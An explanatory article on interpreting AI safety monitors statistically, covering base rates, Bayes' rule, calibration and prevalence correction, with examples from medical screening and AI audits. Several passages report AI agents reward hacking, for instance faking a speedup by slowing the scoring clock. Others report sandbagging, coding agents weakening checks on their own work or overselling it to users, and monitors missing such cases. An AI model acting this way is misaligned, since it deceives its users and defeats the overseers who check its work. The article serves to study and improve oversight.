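# How to act on AI safety monitors that predict risk across many cases but misjudge single ones

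## Why a signal can predict risk and still be wrong about most cases

Deployers, the organisations that offer AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents to users, watch those systems with monitors. A monitor is any automated check that scores or labels a system's outputs, conversations or accounts. It may be a small classifier that recognises one type of content, a language model that grades transcripts, or a program that reads the system's internal activity. The deployer usually sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every item that scores above it. A flag can lead to a blocked reply, a human review, a warning or a closed account. Popular services carry far more conversations than staff could read, so the flags largely determine which ones a person reads.

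Behaviour flags mark conversations in which the AI system, or sometimes its user, seems to have done something wrong. For example, an assistant might promise to keep working on a document and quote delivery times, although it cannot work in the background. Uncertainty flags mark answers that are likely to be wrong. For example, a monitor might estimate that an answer to a physician's question about whether two drugs interact has only an even chance of being correct. Reliance flags mark signs that someone is unusually dependent on the system, such as a user writing that she cannot get through the day without it.

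Each of these flags picks out a group of conversations in which trouble is more frequent than in the rest. This doesn't mean that a given flagged conversation contains trouble, or that most of the trouble is flagged, and often neither is true.

### A signal that doubles the risk

OpenAI published a clear example in January 2026. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company used language models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to judge whether the assistant had caused it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

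The ratio alone isn't enough to judge worsening mood as an alarm, because it leaves out how common worsening mood and violations are. Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in ten shows worsening mood, and that violations occur in 4% of those conversations and 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 conversations, 4 of the 100 with worsening mood would contain a violation, as would 18 of the remaining 900. A deployer who treated every case of worsening mood as a violation would be wrong in 96 of those 100 cases and would catch only 4 of the 22 violations, or 18%. The other 18 violations occur in conversations without worsening mood, because there are nine times as many of them.

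Even if the association were much stronger, with violations ten times as common in the conversations with worsening mood (20% against 2%), the signal would catch 20 of 38 violations, and 80% of its flags would still be wrong.

This doesn't count against what OpenAI did, because Sheahan treats mood as a way to choose conversations for closer inspection, and even a doubling of the violation rate helps with that. Under the invented rates, a reader would find 4 violations in 100 conversations with worsening mood, compared with about 2 in 100 random ones. The doubling is somewhat uncertain, though, because AI judges identified the violations. A judge asked to explain a bad mood may find fault more readily than one reading a contented conversation.

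### The basic measures and Bayes' rule

Four numbers describe the example. The base rate is the share of all items that have the problem, here 22 in 1,000, or 2.2%. Sensitivity is the share of items with the problem that the monitor flags, here 4 of 22, or 18%. The false-positive rate is the share of items without the problem that the monitor flags, here 96 of 978, or 9.8%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that have the problem, here 4%. Medical writers often call sensitivity the detection rate and report specificity (100% minus the false-positive rate) instead of the false-positive rate. Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

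People easily confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, because both concern items that have the problem and also have a flag. Sensitivity starts from the problem and asks how often a flag follows. Positive predictive value starts from the flag and asks how often there is a problem behind it. Bayes' rule connects them. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. Items that have the problem and get a flag make up a share *s* × *b* of everything. Items that lack the problem and get a flag make up *f* × (1 − *b*). The flagged items are these two groups together, so

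positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The rule is easier to use in the form of odds, the number of items with the problem set against the number without it:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (*s* / *f*).

The factor *s* / *f* is the likelihood ratio. For the mood signal, it is 18% divided by 9.8%, or about 1.85. Multiplying odds of 22 to 978 by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 96.

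A hypothetical chatbot service has 1,000,000 conversations a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its monitor detects harm far better than a reading of the user's mood would, flagging 90% of the harmful conversations and only 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

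Of the 20,880 flags, 900 are correct, a positive predictive value of 4.3%. The base rate is 0.1%, so a flagged conversation is 43 times as likely to be harmful as one drawn at random. A reviewer who opens flagged conversations finds a harmful one in about every 23, instead of one in every thousand. But about 96% of the flags are false, and the monitor misses 100 harmful conversations. There are also about 21 flags for every harmful conversation, so the number of flags doesn't indicate the amount of harm until someone corrects it for the monitor's errors.

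This monitor and the mood signal have almost the same positive predictive value, 4.3% and 4%, but the monitor is much better. The mood signal less than doubles the odds of a fairly common problem. The monitor multiplies the odds by 45, but the problem it detects is 22 times as rare. Positive predictive value depends on both the monitor and its traffic, so it can change a great deal when only the traffic changes.

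Published evaluations can mislead when harmful cases are more common in the test than in real use. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports a test of SHIELD, a system that supervises companion chatbots, on 498 conversations, of which 12.9% were concerning. SHIELD caught 59.4% of the concerning conversations and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the appropriate ones, so 63.3% of its flags were correct. If it kept the same error rates on a service where 1% of conversations were concerning, about 11% of its flags would be correct, by Bayes' rule. If 0.1% were concerning, about 1% of its flags would be correct.

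*SITO* (2026) reports a test of a commercial text-safety service that missed about one in nine harmful English messages. At a base rate of 1%, the error rates in that test would mean that only 18% to 36% of flags for social engineering, bullying and the recruitment of people to move stolen money were correct. The service flagged no harmless messages in three other categories, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English examples, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, one flag in five would be correct. When the problem is rare, a false-positive rate too low to show up in a modest test set can still make most flags wrong.

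### Strong association and weak classification

Many of the flags are false because violations are rare. The mood signal missed 82% of the violations because it is only weakly associated with them, not because they are rare, since sensitivity does not depend on the base rate. Medical statisticians have shown how strong an association must be before it sorts cases well.

In 1999, Nicholas Wald and colleagues argued in the *British Medical Journal* that a risk factor is hardly ever good enough to serve as a screening test. *How physiology solves the gene‐centric impasse* (Noble and Bourret, 2026) quotes them at length. Suppose the odds of a disease are 200 times as high among the fifth of people with the highest readings as among the fifth with the lowest, a ratio few known risk factors come near. A test based on such a factor would still detect no more than about 56% of affected people if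 it wrongly flagged 5% of unaffected people. The calculation assumes that readings follow bell curves of similar width in affected and unaffected people, as they commonly do.

The figure of 200 sounds more impressive than it is because it compares the two ends of the range. Most people, sick or well, have readings near the middle, where the factor is little help in telling them apart. A test's accuracy depends on how far apart the bell curves of affected and unaffected people are. In *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, Hingorani (2025) calculates this for scores that add up many small genetic influences on a disease. To detect 80% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate, the two groups' averages must be 2.5 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 2,284 between the highest and lowest fifths. A typical genetic score has a separation of 0.4 standard deviations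 and an odds ratio of 3, and detects 11% of cases at the same false-positive rate. If 10% of people get the disease, the odds of having it after a positive result are about 1 to 4, so about 80% of positive results are false even though the disease is not rare.

Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, the working-paper version of an article from 2004, make the argument for markers that are simply present or absent, as a flag is. For such a marker the odds ratio is

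odds ratio = (*s* / (1 − *s*)) × ((1 − *f*) / *f*).

One example is oestrogen replacement therapy taken without a second hormone, a recognised risk factor for cancer of the womb lining. Its odds ratio is about 3, which epidemiologists regard as strong. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a marker with an odds ratio of 3 catches only 25% of cases. Catching 80% of cases would raise the false-positive rate to almost 60%. To catch 80% while keeping the false-positive rate at 10%, a marker would need an odds ratio of 36.

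An odds ratio of 3 is compatible with both of those error patterns and many others. Pepe and colleagues conclude that researchers should report sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately, because no single measure of association can replace both. By the same formula, the mood signal has an odds ratio of about 2 and the invented monitor has one of 441. So the monitor meets the standard that medical risk factors don't, because it sorts harmful from harmless conversations well. Most of its flags are false only because harm is so rare.

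In *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, Cook objects to judging risk models only by how well they separate the sick from the well. A marker with an odds ratio of 3 may barely change the usual measure of separation but still meaningfully change a patient's estimated risk. For example, an odds ratio of 3 raises a risk of 10% to 25%. A doctor might reasonably treat at 25% and not at 10%, even though three in four patients at 25% would stay well without treatment.

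Cook and Pepe are answering different questions, and both answers apply to monitors. It can be accurate to say that about 4% of a group of flagged conversations are harmful, and that can be a good reason to act on the group, even though calling any one of those conversations harmful would usually be wrong. How high the risk must be to justify a particular action depends on how much harm would come from acting unnecessarily and from failing to act when needed.

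Cook's point does require the estimate to be calibrated, meaning that predicted rates match observed ones. For example, 10% of the items that a monitor scores at 10% should have the problem. A well-calibrated monitor may still be unable to tell one item from another. If 30% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a monitor that gives every answer a 30% chance of being wrong is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answer to check.

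### Rarity, overlap and missing information

A flag can be wrong about a single case for three reasons, each needing a different remedy: the problem is rare, the monitor gives similar scores to good and bad items, or the monitor's input doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the item is good or bad.

When harm is rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. A monitor with no false positives would avoid this problem, and a better monitor can reduce it, but its false-positive rate must be much lower. For half of the flags in the invented service to be correct, with sensitivity still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%. If harm were ten times rarer, the rate would have to fall to 0.009%.

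A better monitor most directly reduces overlap, and good recent evidence shows by how much. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared ways to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, using 1,953 answers to benchmark questions. They measured separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. After statistical correction, the stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.009 between predicted and observed rates, but its AUROC was 0.644. A separate model that Hayes and colleagues trained to read the question and the answer reached 0.863. Its calibration was worse, with a gap of 0.107, so a deployer who looked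 only at calibration would have picked the monitor that was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

If the scores for correct and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, a signal with an AUROC of 0.644 catches about 13% of wrong answers while flagging 5% of correct ones. At the same 5% rate, a signal with an AUROC of 0.863 catches about 46%, which still leaves more than half of the wrong answers unflagged. The AUROC fell to an average of 0.814 on thirteen models whose answers were not used in training.

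Some overlap between the scores of good and bad cases is hard to remove because the errors look like good work. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) splits a model's uncertainty into parts that come from an ambiguous question, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness in how it picks words. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all of these parts predicted failure poorly, probably because the model often followed a wrong line of reasoning with confidence, which left little uncertainty to detect.

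A monitor can also misjudge a case because information is missing. If two conversations are identical up to the moment of the flag and only one later ends in harm, every monitor that reads them must give both the same score. The best it can do is give the correct probability of harm. In a case Sheahan describes, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in words that could mean either some cells or whole rows. The assistant guessed rows and offered no backup. A careful monitor could have detected the ambiguity and the risk, but the user's meaning became clear only after they ran the code, lost the data and complained.

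Reliance flags have this limit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Moderate or severe potential became steadily more common as signs of reliance grew stronger. But the researchers stress that reliance alone does not show disempowerment, since people reasonably defer to doctors too. Judging whether a particular user was harmed requires knowing what that user values and what they did afterwards, and a transcript often contains neither. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had actually adopted a distorted view of reality. They think such figures are probably underestimates, because someone who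 regrets following the assistant's advice may never come back to say so.

A monitor may detect reasoning errors almost perfectly and still fail to predict which ones will lead to a wrong answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes an experiment with errors planted in a language model's reasoning. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, distinguished reasoning with a planted error from clean reasoning with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. The same probes did little or no better than chance at predicting which errors would make the final answer wrong. A probe built for that purpose might have done better, so the result does not prove that the outcome was unpredictable. But a deployer who needs to predict failures cannot treat a near-perfect score on detecting errors as evidence that a monitor can do so.

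Running a stronger monitor on the same material can help show whether false flags come from overlap or missing information, which counting them cannot. In the work of Hayes and colleagues, the jump from 0.644 to 0.863 shows that the questions and answers contained much of the information that the models' stated confidence missed. If successive improved monitors do no better on the same transcripts, the remaining errors more probably come from information the transcripts leave out. New information, such as the user's answer to a question asked before the macro deletes anything, will then help more than further work on the score.

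## Measuring the monitor's errors and estimating how common a problem is

The monitor in the invented chatbot service was known to flag 90% of harmful conversations and 2% of harmless ones. A real deployer has to measure those rates, and a vendor's figures are a poor substitute because they come from other traffic. The deployer first defines the problem, decides what counts as one item and gets trustworthy labels for representative traffic. It then measures how much of the problem the monitor catches at a false-positive rate that reviewers can handle, and after that checks calibration and looks for groups of users on whom the monitor does worse. The deployer can use the same measurements to estimate how common the problem is from the number of flags.

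### Defining the problem and choosing the unit

A problem should be defined in enough detail that two careful people who read the same conversation would usually agree on whether it has the problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied coding sessions for the research lab Transluce. One of the problems was "monitor evasion", in which a coding agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission. Zhang used a language model as the judge and gave it several pages of rules. Under these rules, deleting the line that failed in a test counts as evasion, but correcting a faulty test doesn't. A user who writes "just get it done" hasn't agreed to skip a review, but saying yes after the agent has explained the bypass counts as permission. Switching a check off is evasion even if the agent later restores it. A different choice on any of these points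 would have changed the rate the study found.

The definition must also specify whether failed attempts count as misbehaviour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, counts them in its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains labelled records of AI agents at work. An agent that tried to cheat and failed is labelled as misbehaving, partly because success is often hard to define and partly because failed attempts may appear before competent ones. A deployer who cares only about actual damage needs different labels, and the same monitor would have a lower positive predictive value when measured against them.

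A monitor's errors can be counted per message, per conversation or per account, and the choice can change the results a lot. For example, Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested its second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. When they counted each visit once, 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, depending on the health system. When they counted every score separately, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of the scores above the same thresholds.

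Both sets of figures are right. The hospital needs the figure per visit if a flag puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, and the figure per score if a flag calls a nurse to the bedside.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose a monitor reads single messages and wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. If its errors are independent, it will flag about 2% of harmless conversations that are 20 messages long. Someone with 30 such conversations a month has a 45% chance of at least one false flag that month. Real errors aren't independent, because the same innocent habits repeatedly trigger a monitor. Fewer people would get a false flag, but some of them, such as a crime novelist, would get one repeatedly. A deployer that warns or suspends accounts should therefore measure errors per account, even if the monitor reads messages.

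### Getting labels

The cleanest way to find out which items really have the problem is to draw items at random from live traffic and have people read them closely. But if 0.1% of conversations are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 harmful ones, so most people who build test sets search for examples rather than sampling at random.

METR gathered examples of two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating, for example by changing the program that marks the work. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. METR collected 10,919 records, covering 21 models and 403 software and research tasks. It searched them for odd scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack", used some automated classification, and had people check each case of reward hacking. It found 103 cases of reward hacking that nobody had prompted, but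 no severe sandbagging. To create examples of sandbagging, METR instructed a model to underperform in various ways and had a second model delete mentions of those instructions from the first model's written reasoning.

Such a collection is useful for comparing monitors, but the proportion of bad cases in it depends on where METR looked, and METR warns against treating it as a base rate. The cases are also limited to those a search can find. A monitor may be much more sensitive to cheating that produces a strange score than to cheating that produces a believable one.

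Errors in the labels distort the results too. METR presumed 8,229 records harmless without having a person read them, and estimates that about 6% of them are mislabelled. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless records and catches 90% of misbehaviour. If 6% of the records labelled harmless actually contain misbehaviour, the monitor's measured false-positive rate on them would be 7.3%, mostly because it correctly flagged mislabelled records. METR avoided this by measuring its monitors only on the 2,690 records that people had reviewed.

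Labels can also depend on the monitor, which makes it look better than it is. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition of sepsis that requires doctors to have taken a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed therefore doesn't count as a case, and the miss isn't counted against the model. The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert might have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which might in turn have made the patient meet the definition. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels after the new version came into use. Deployers can avoid most of this bias by hiding the monitor's score from labelers and having them read some unflagged items as well.

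### Test sets full of obvious cases

The first version of the Epic model, released in 2018, is the best-known warning against trusting a developer's own tests. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises their results, which were much worse than those reported earlier. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, caught 33% of sepsis cases and had a positive predictive value of 12%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

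Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including outcome labels that didn't follow clinical criteria and poor transfer from one hospital to another. The most instructive is that the model took antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, and a test then counts this as a correct prediction even though the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. A test that includes many such patients measures how well the model recognises cases already obvious to the staff.

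One remedy is to count only the scores given before the first sign that someone has noticed the problem. Wong and colleagues did this for the second version by ignoring every score after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. The first version had not maintained its performance under the same test.

A chatbot deployer makes a similar mistake by building a test set from conversations that users reported or an older filter blocked. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of blatant cases and 50% of subtle ones. If 90% of the cases in the test set are blatant, its sensitivity there is 93%. If only 40% are blatant in real traffic, its sensitivity falls to 69%. Easy harmless examples make the false-positive rate look too low. A monitor for self-harm will rarely flag a request for a cake recipe, but may well flag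 a nurse's question about overdoses.

Matched pairs partly address that second difficulty. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compiled 3,010 examples in which each task appears once with a misbehaving response and once with a harmless one, so a monitor can't succeed just by recognising risky subjects. The 22 language models they tested as monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour, and those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Some of that trade-off may reflect strictness more than skill, because each model gave a yes or no, and a strict model would miss less and raise more false alarms than an equally able lenient one.

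Error rates varied widely with the kind of misbehaviour. The monitors caught open safety violations most easily but often missed sycophancy, where a model adopts a wrong answer because the user hinted at it. When Yang and colleagues asked them to quote evidence for their verdicts, the monitors missed fewer safety violations, but false alarms rose sharply. A deployer who edits a monitor's prompt therefore needs to measure its errors again.

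Training a monitor on known problems helped very little with others. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on insecure code, which cut the share of insecure code cases it missed from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But the same trained model missed 86% of coding cases in which the agent had exploited a loophole in the task. A monitor trained on all 153,581 of their examples missed 70% of loophole cases, compared with 49% before any training. So a deployer needs to measure sensitivity separately for each kind of problem, and a monitor that catches ordinary failures may not catch those meant to avoid detection.

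### Sensitivity at an affordable false-positive rate

Reviewers only have time to check a limited number of false positives. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation, given the number of records and the hours available. At that rate, the best monitors METR tested caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

A 5% false-positive rate is too high for a popular chatbot. In the invented service, it would produce almost 50,000 false flags a month. If the reviewers can read 5,000 conversations a month, and about 900 of the flags are correct, the false-positive rate has to be around 0.4%. The deployer needs to know the monitor's sensitivity at that rate. The AUROC doesn't give it, because it averages sensitivity over all possible false-positive rates, including many that would produce too many flags to review.

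Low rates are also hard to measure. METR had 1,014 harmless records that people had checked. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.4% would flag about four of them, and a count of four is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 1%. Sensitivity estimates are also imprecise when there are few bad cases. With 103 examples of reward hacking, a measured sensitivity of 87% could reflect a true value between about 79% and 92%.

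The test should give the monitor the same material it will have in use. METR's monitors read the agents' written reasoning where it was available. When METR hid that reasoning, detection of reward hacking barely changed, but detection of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) got noticeably worse. Reward hacking usually leaves traces in the code, while sandbagged work may look like an honest failure.

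Newer models have improved on these results, though unevenly. Andy Hall and Dan Thompson wrote *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) after METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of them. Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests on its labelled records, using two of the models METR had tested and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's prompt nearly unchanged to make the results comparable, and added a second set of records of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

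At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, up from 87% a year earlier, and around 80% of the sandbagging, up from 78%. One would expect so little improvement in sandbagging detection if the transcripts lack the information needed to catch the remaining cases, although the test can't rule out other causes. The 80% may also be generous, because most of the sandbagging examples came from instructed models and were often fairly obvious.

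Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the records. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would probably have worked. For a deployer, refusals are a third result besides "flagged" and "not flagged", and leaving them out of the calculation can make a monitor look much more sensitive than it is. If a monitor refuses to read 10% of harmful conversations and catches 90% of the rest, its sensitivity across all harmful conversations is 81%.

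### Calibration and subgroups

A deployer can lower the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.4% by raising the threshold only if the scores are spread out. METR had its monitors score runs from 0 to 10 and found that most rarely gave scores between the two extremes, so there may be no threshold that gives 0.4%. METR also found confident mistakes, including one where an agent had to make a program run faster and instead slowed down the clock that the scoring program used, so that its work appeared 1,000 times faster. The monitor gave this run a score of 0 and praised the agent's "valid algorithmic optimizations".

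To check calibration, the deployer groups labelled items by score and compares the predicted rate of harm in each group with the observed rate. If the sample doesn't match live traffic, the deployer must reweight it. A score that means an even chance of harm in a test set where half the items are harmful may mean a chance of one in 1,000 in live traffic, where harmful items are rarer.

The same score can also mean different things in different places. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis model caught 60% of cases at a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, although each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. At those settings, the false-positive rate ranged from 4% to 17%. A hospital that copied its threshold from another could have had several times as many false alerts as it expected, or missed many more patients.

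Differences of this kind also occur within a single service. Suppose 5% of conversations are in a language for which the monitor's false-positive rate is 10%. The overall rate could still be 2%, but a quarter of all false flags would fall on speakers of that language. Wong and colleagues checked their model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that its performance varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group, with no other large differences. For a chatbot, language, product and type of customer are obvious categories to check. Error rates also drift after launch, so they need to be measured repeatedly.

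### From the flag rate to the true rate

A deployer who knows the monitor's error rates can work back from the number of flags to how common the problem is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction for medical screening in 1978. Write *r* for the flag rate, the share of all items that the monitor flags, and *b*, *s* and *f* for the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate as before. The flag rate is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so

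*r* = *s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*) = *f* + *b* × (*s* − *f*).

Solving for the base rate gives

*b* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The deployer subtracts the flags that would appear even if nothing were wrong, then scales up the rest to account for missed cases. In the invented service, subtracting 2% from the flag rate of 2.088% leaves 0.088%, and dividing that by 0.88 gives 0.1%, the true rate.

The trouble is that almost all of the flag rate consists of false positives. A small mistake about the false-positive rate therefore ruins the estimate, while a mistake about sensitivity matters far less:

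| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimate if sensitivity is 80% | Estimate if sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0.24% | 0.21% |
| 2.0% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 2.1% | −0.02% | −0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate can double the estimate or make it negative. To place the true rate between 0.05% and 0.15%, the deployer must know the false-positive rate to within 0.044 percentage points, which takes at least 390,000 labelled harmless conversations. The deployer could get the same precision without a monitor by reading a random sample of about 15,000 conversations.

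Reviewers can do better by reading a random sample of the flags. The harmful conversations that the monitor catches make up a share *s* × *b* of all traffic, which is also the flag rate multiplied by the positive predictive value. So

*b* = flag rate × positive predictive value / sensitivity.

If reviewers read 1,000 of the month's 20,880 flags, they should find about 43 harmful conversations. Allowing for chance, this puts the true rate between 0.07% and 0.13% if the monitor's sensitivity is 90%. The estimate no longer depends on the false-positive rate, but if the monitor catches only 45% of harm, the true rate is twice as high. Reviewers can check the monitor's sensitivity only by sampling unflagged conversations too.

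A change in the true rate of harm is easier to estimate than the rate itself. If the flag rate rises from 2.088% to 2.176% and the monitor's error rates stay the same, the true rate has risen by 0.1 percentage points, whether the false-positive rate is 1.9% or 2.1%. But a small increase in the false-positive rate would produce the same rise in flags with no change in harm.

Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet a workable way to catch nearly every case. An auditor can measure prevalence well only when the problem is common compared with the uncertainty about the auditor's false-positive rate. Suppose 10% of agent runs involve sandbagging, and an auditor catches 80% of those runs with a false-positive rate of 5%. It will flag 12.5% of all runs. If the deployer is wrong about the false-positive rate by half a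 percentage point, the prevalence estimate, corrected for the auditor's errors, is still between 9.4% and 10.6%, even though the auditor misses a fifth of the cases. If only 0.1% of runs involve sandbagging, the same mistake gives estimates from below zero to almost 0.8%.

### Combining many flags with a few labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the error rates measured in a test also hold for live traffic. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that assumption by measuring the monitor's error on a random sample of the same traffic. Give each item a label of 1 if it has the problem and 0 if it doesn't, and a flag of 1 or 0 in the same way. Then

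estimated rate = flag rate in all traffic + average of (label − flag) in the labelled sample.

The second term corrects the first. If reviewers labeled 10,000 random conversations from the invented service, they would typically find 10 harmful ones. The monitor would have flagged 9 of these, plus 200 harmless ones. Label minus flag is +1 for the missed case, −1 for each false flag and 0 for everything else, so the average is −1.99%. Adding this to the flag rate of 2.088% gives an estimate that about 0.1% of conversations are harmful. The method also works with scores instead of flags, and the estimate is correct on average however bad the monitor is.

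The estimate is correct on average but imprecise. The number of false flags in a sample of that size could easily be 27 higher or lower by chance, which would move the estimate by 0.27 percentage points, almost three times the rate the deployer wants to know. Counting the 10 harmful conversations and ignoring the monitor gives an error of about 0.06 points. A later version of the method, PPI++, deals with this by giving the monitor less weight when it is less informative. Here the best weight is about 0.04, and using the monitor with 10,000 labels is about as precise as using 10,400 labels alone, so even a good monitor adds almost nothing to a random sample when harm is rare.

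A monitor can make estimates of how often a common problem occurs much more precise. If 20% of answers are wrong, and the monitor catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%, then combining 1,000 labelled answers with a very large number of unlabelled ones checked by the monitor gives an estimate about as precise as 3,000 labelled answers would alone.

Researchers have started to apply these corrections to AI judges, the language models that grade other models' answers. Without correction, if a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly fails 10% of good answers, a model that fails 5% of the time will appear to fail 14% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a Rogan-Gladen-type correction and shows how to calculate a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about the judge's own error rates. People who report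 a judge's raw score usually leave that uncertainty out.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's errors with human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The tripled value in the example above was possible because the monitor judges 94% of answers correctly, while the model it checks answers only 80% correctly. Deployers of the strongest models may have no judge that is so much more accurate than the model it grades.

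### A rate from real coding sessions

Transluce's study of about 8,600 real coding sessions shows how to read a published rate when the judge's error rates are unknown. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Zhang measured monitor evasion and "overselling", in which an agent gives the user too favourable a picture of its work. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of 4,990 sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% of 4,788 contained severe overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% of 3,671 for evasion and 0.1% of 3,627 for overselling.

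To avoid false positives, Zhang's team read cases that the judge had called severe in 100 random sessions, rewrote the rules, and had a second model argue that the behaviour was absent. But the team reports no sensitivity or false-positive rate for the finished judge, so readers can't apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions, about half of the 1.9% of sessions it flagged would be false positives.

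Transluce's sessions suggest the false-positive rate was much lower than that. A rate of 0.0% means the judge flagged at most one of the 3,671 sessions for severe evasion, so its false-positive rate there was probably no more than about 0.15%. At 0.15%, only seven or eight of the roughly 95 severe cases in SWE-chat would be false. But the rate in SWE-chat could be higher, because Transluce's sessions may have had fewer required checks, and the judge has little chance of wrongly flagging a session that has none.

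Missed cases are probably the larger error. The judge couldn't see the full code, so it often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered, and it had to treat any doubt about severity as a "no". Zhang also found it hard to detect lies by omission, such as an agent declaring its work ready without mentioning that it never started a required review.

The 1.9% also depends heavily on which users were in the data. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. The remaining cases make up about 1% of the sessions. A margin of error that treats every session as independent would be too narrow.

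Zhang warns against using the results to compare models, because people used different models for different tasks. Suppose two models each evade checks in 5% of the sessions that have them. If 80% of one model's sessions have checks and only 20% of the other's do, their overall rates will be 4% and 1%, although they behave identically in sessions with checks. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the difference. A fair comparison would require giving each model the same tasks.

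### The share of AI-written text and the single author

Research on AI-written text shows how estimating a rate differs from judging a case. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews submitted to AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. They made this estimate without deciding which reviews were affected.

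Their method compares how often words appear in text known to come from people and in text known to come from a language model, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the whole collection. Suppose, for simplicity, that it used only the word "commendable", which appears in 1% of human reviews and 5% of AI-written ones. If the word appears in 1.4% of a very large collection, about 10% of the reviews are AI-written, because 90% of 1% plus 10% of 5% is 1.4%. Liang and colleagues used many words, which makes the estimate far more precise.

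The same word is weak evidence against one reviewer. Before anyone reads a review, the odds that it is AI-written are 1 to 9. Finding the word in it raises those odds fivefold to 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. Nearly two in three reviewers who used the word therefore wrote their own reviews, and 95% of the AI-written reviews don't contain it. A full detector uses much more evidence than one word, but a single review is short, and its author's personal style can't be averaged out as it can across many reviews.

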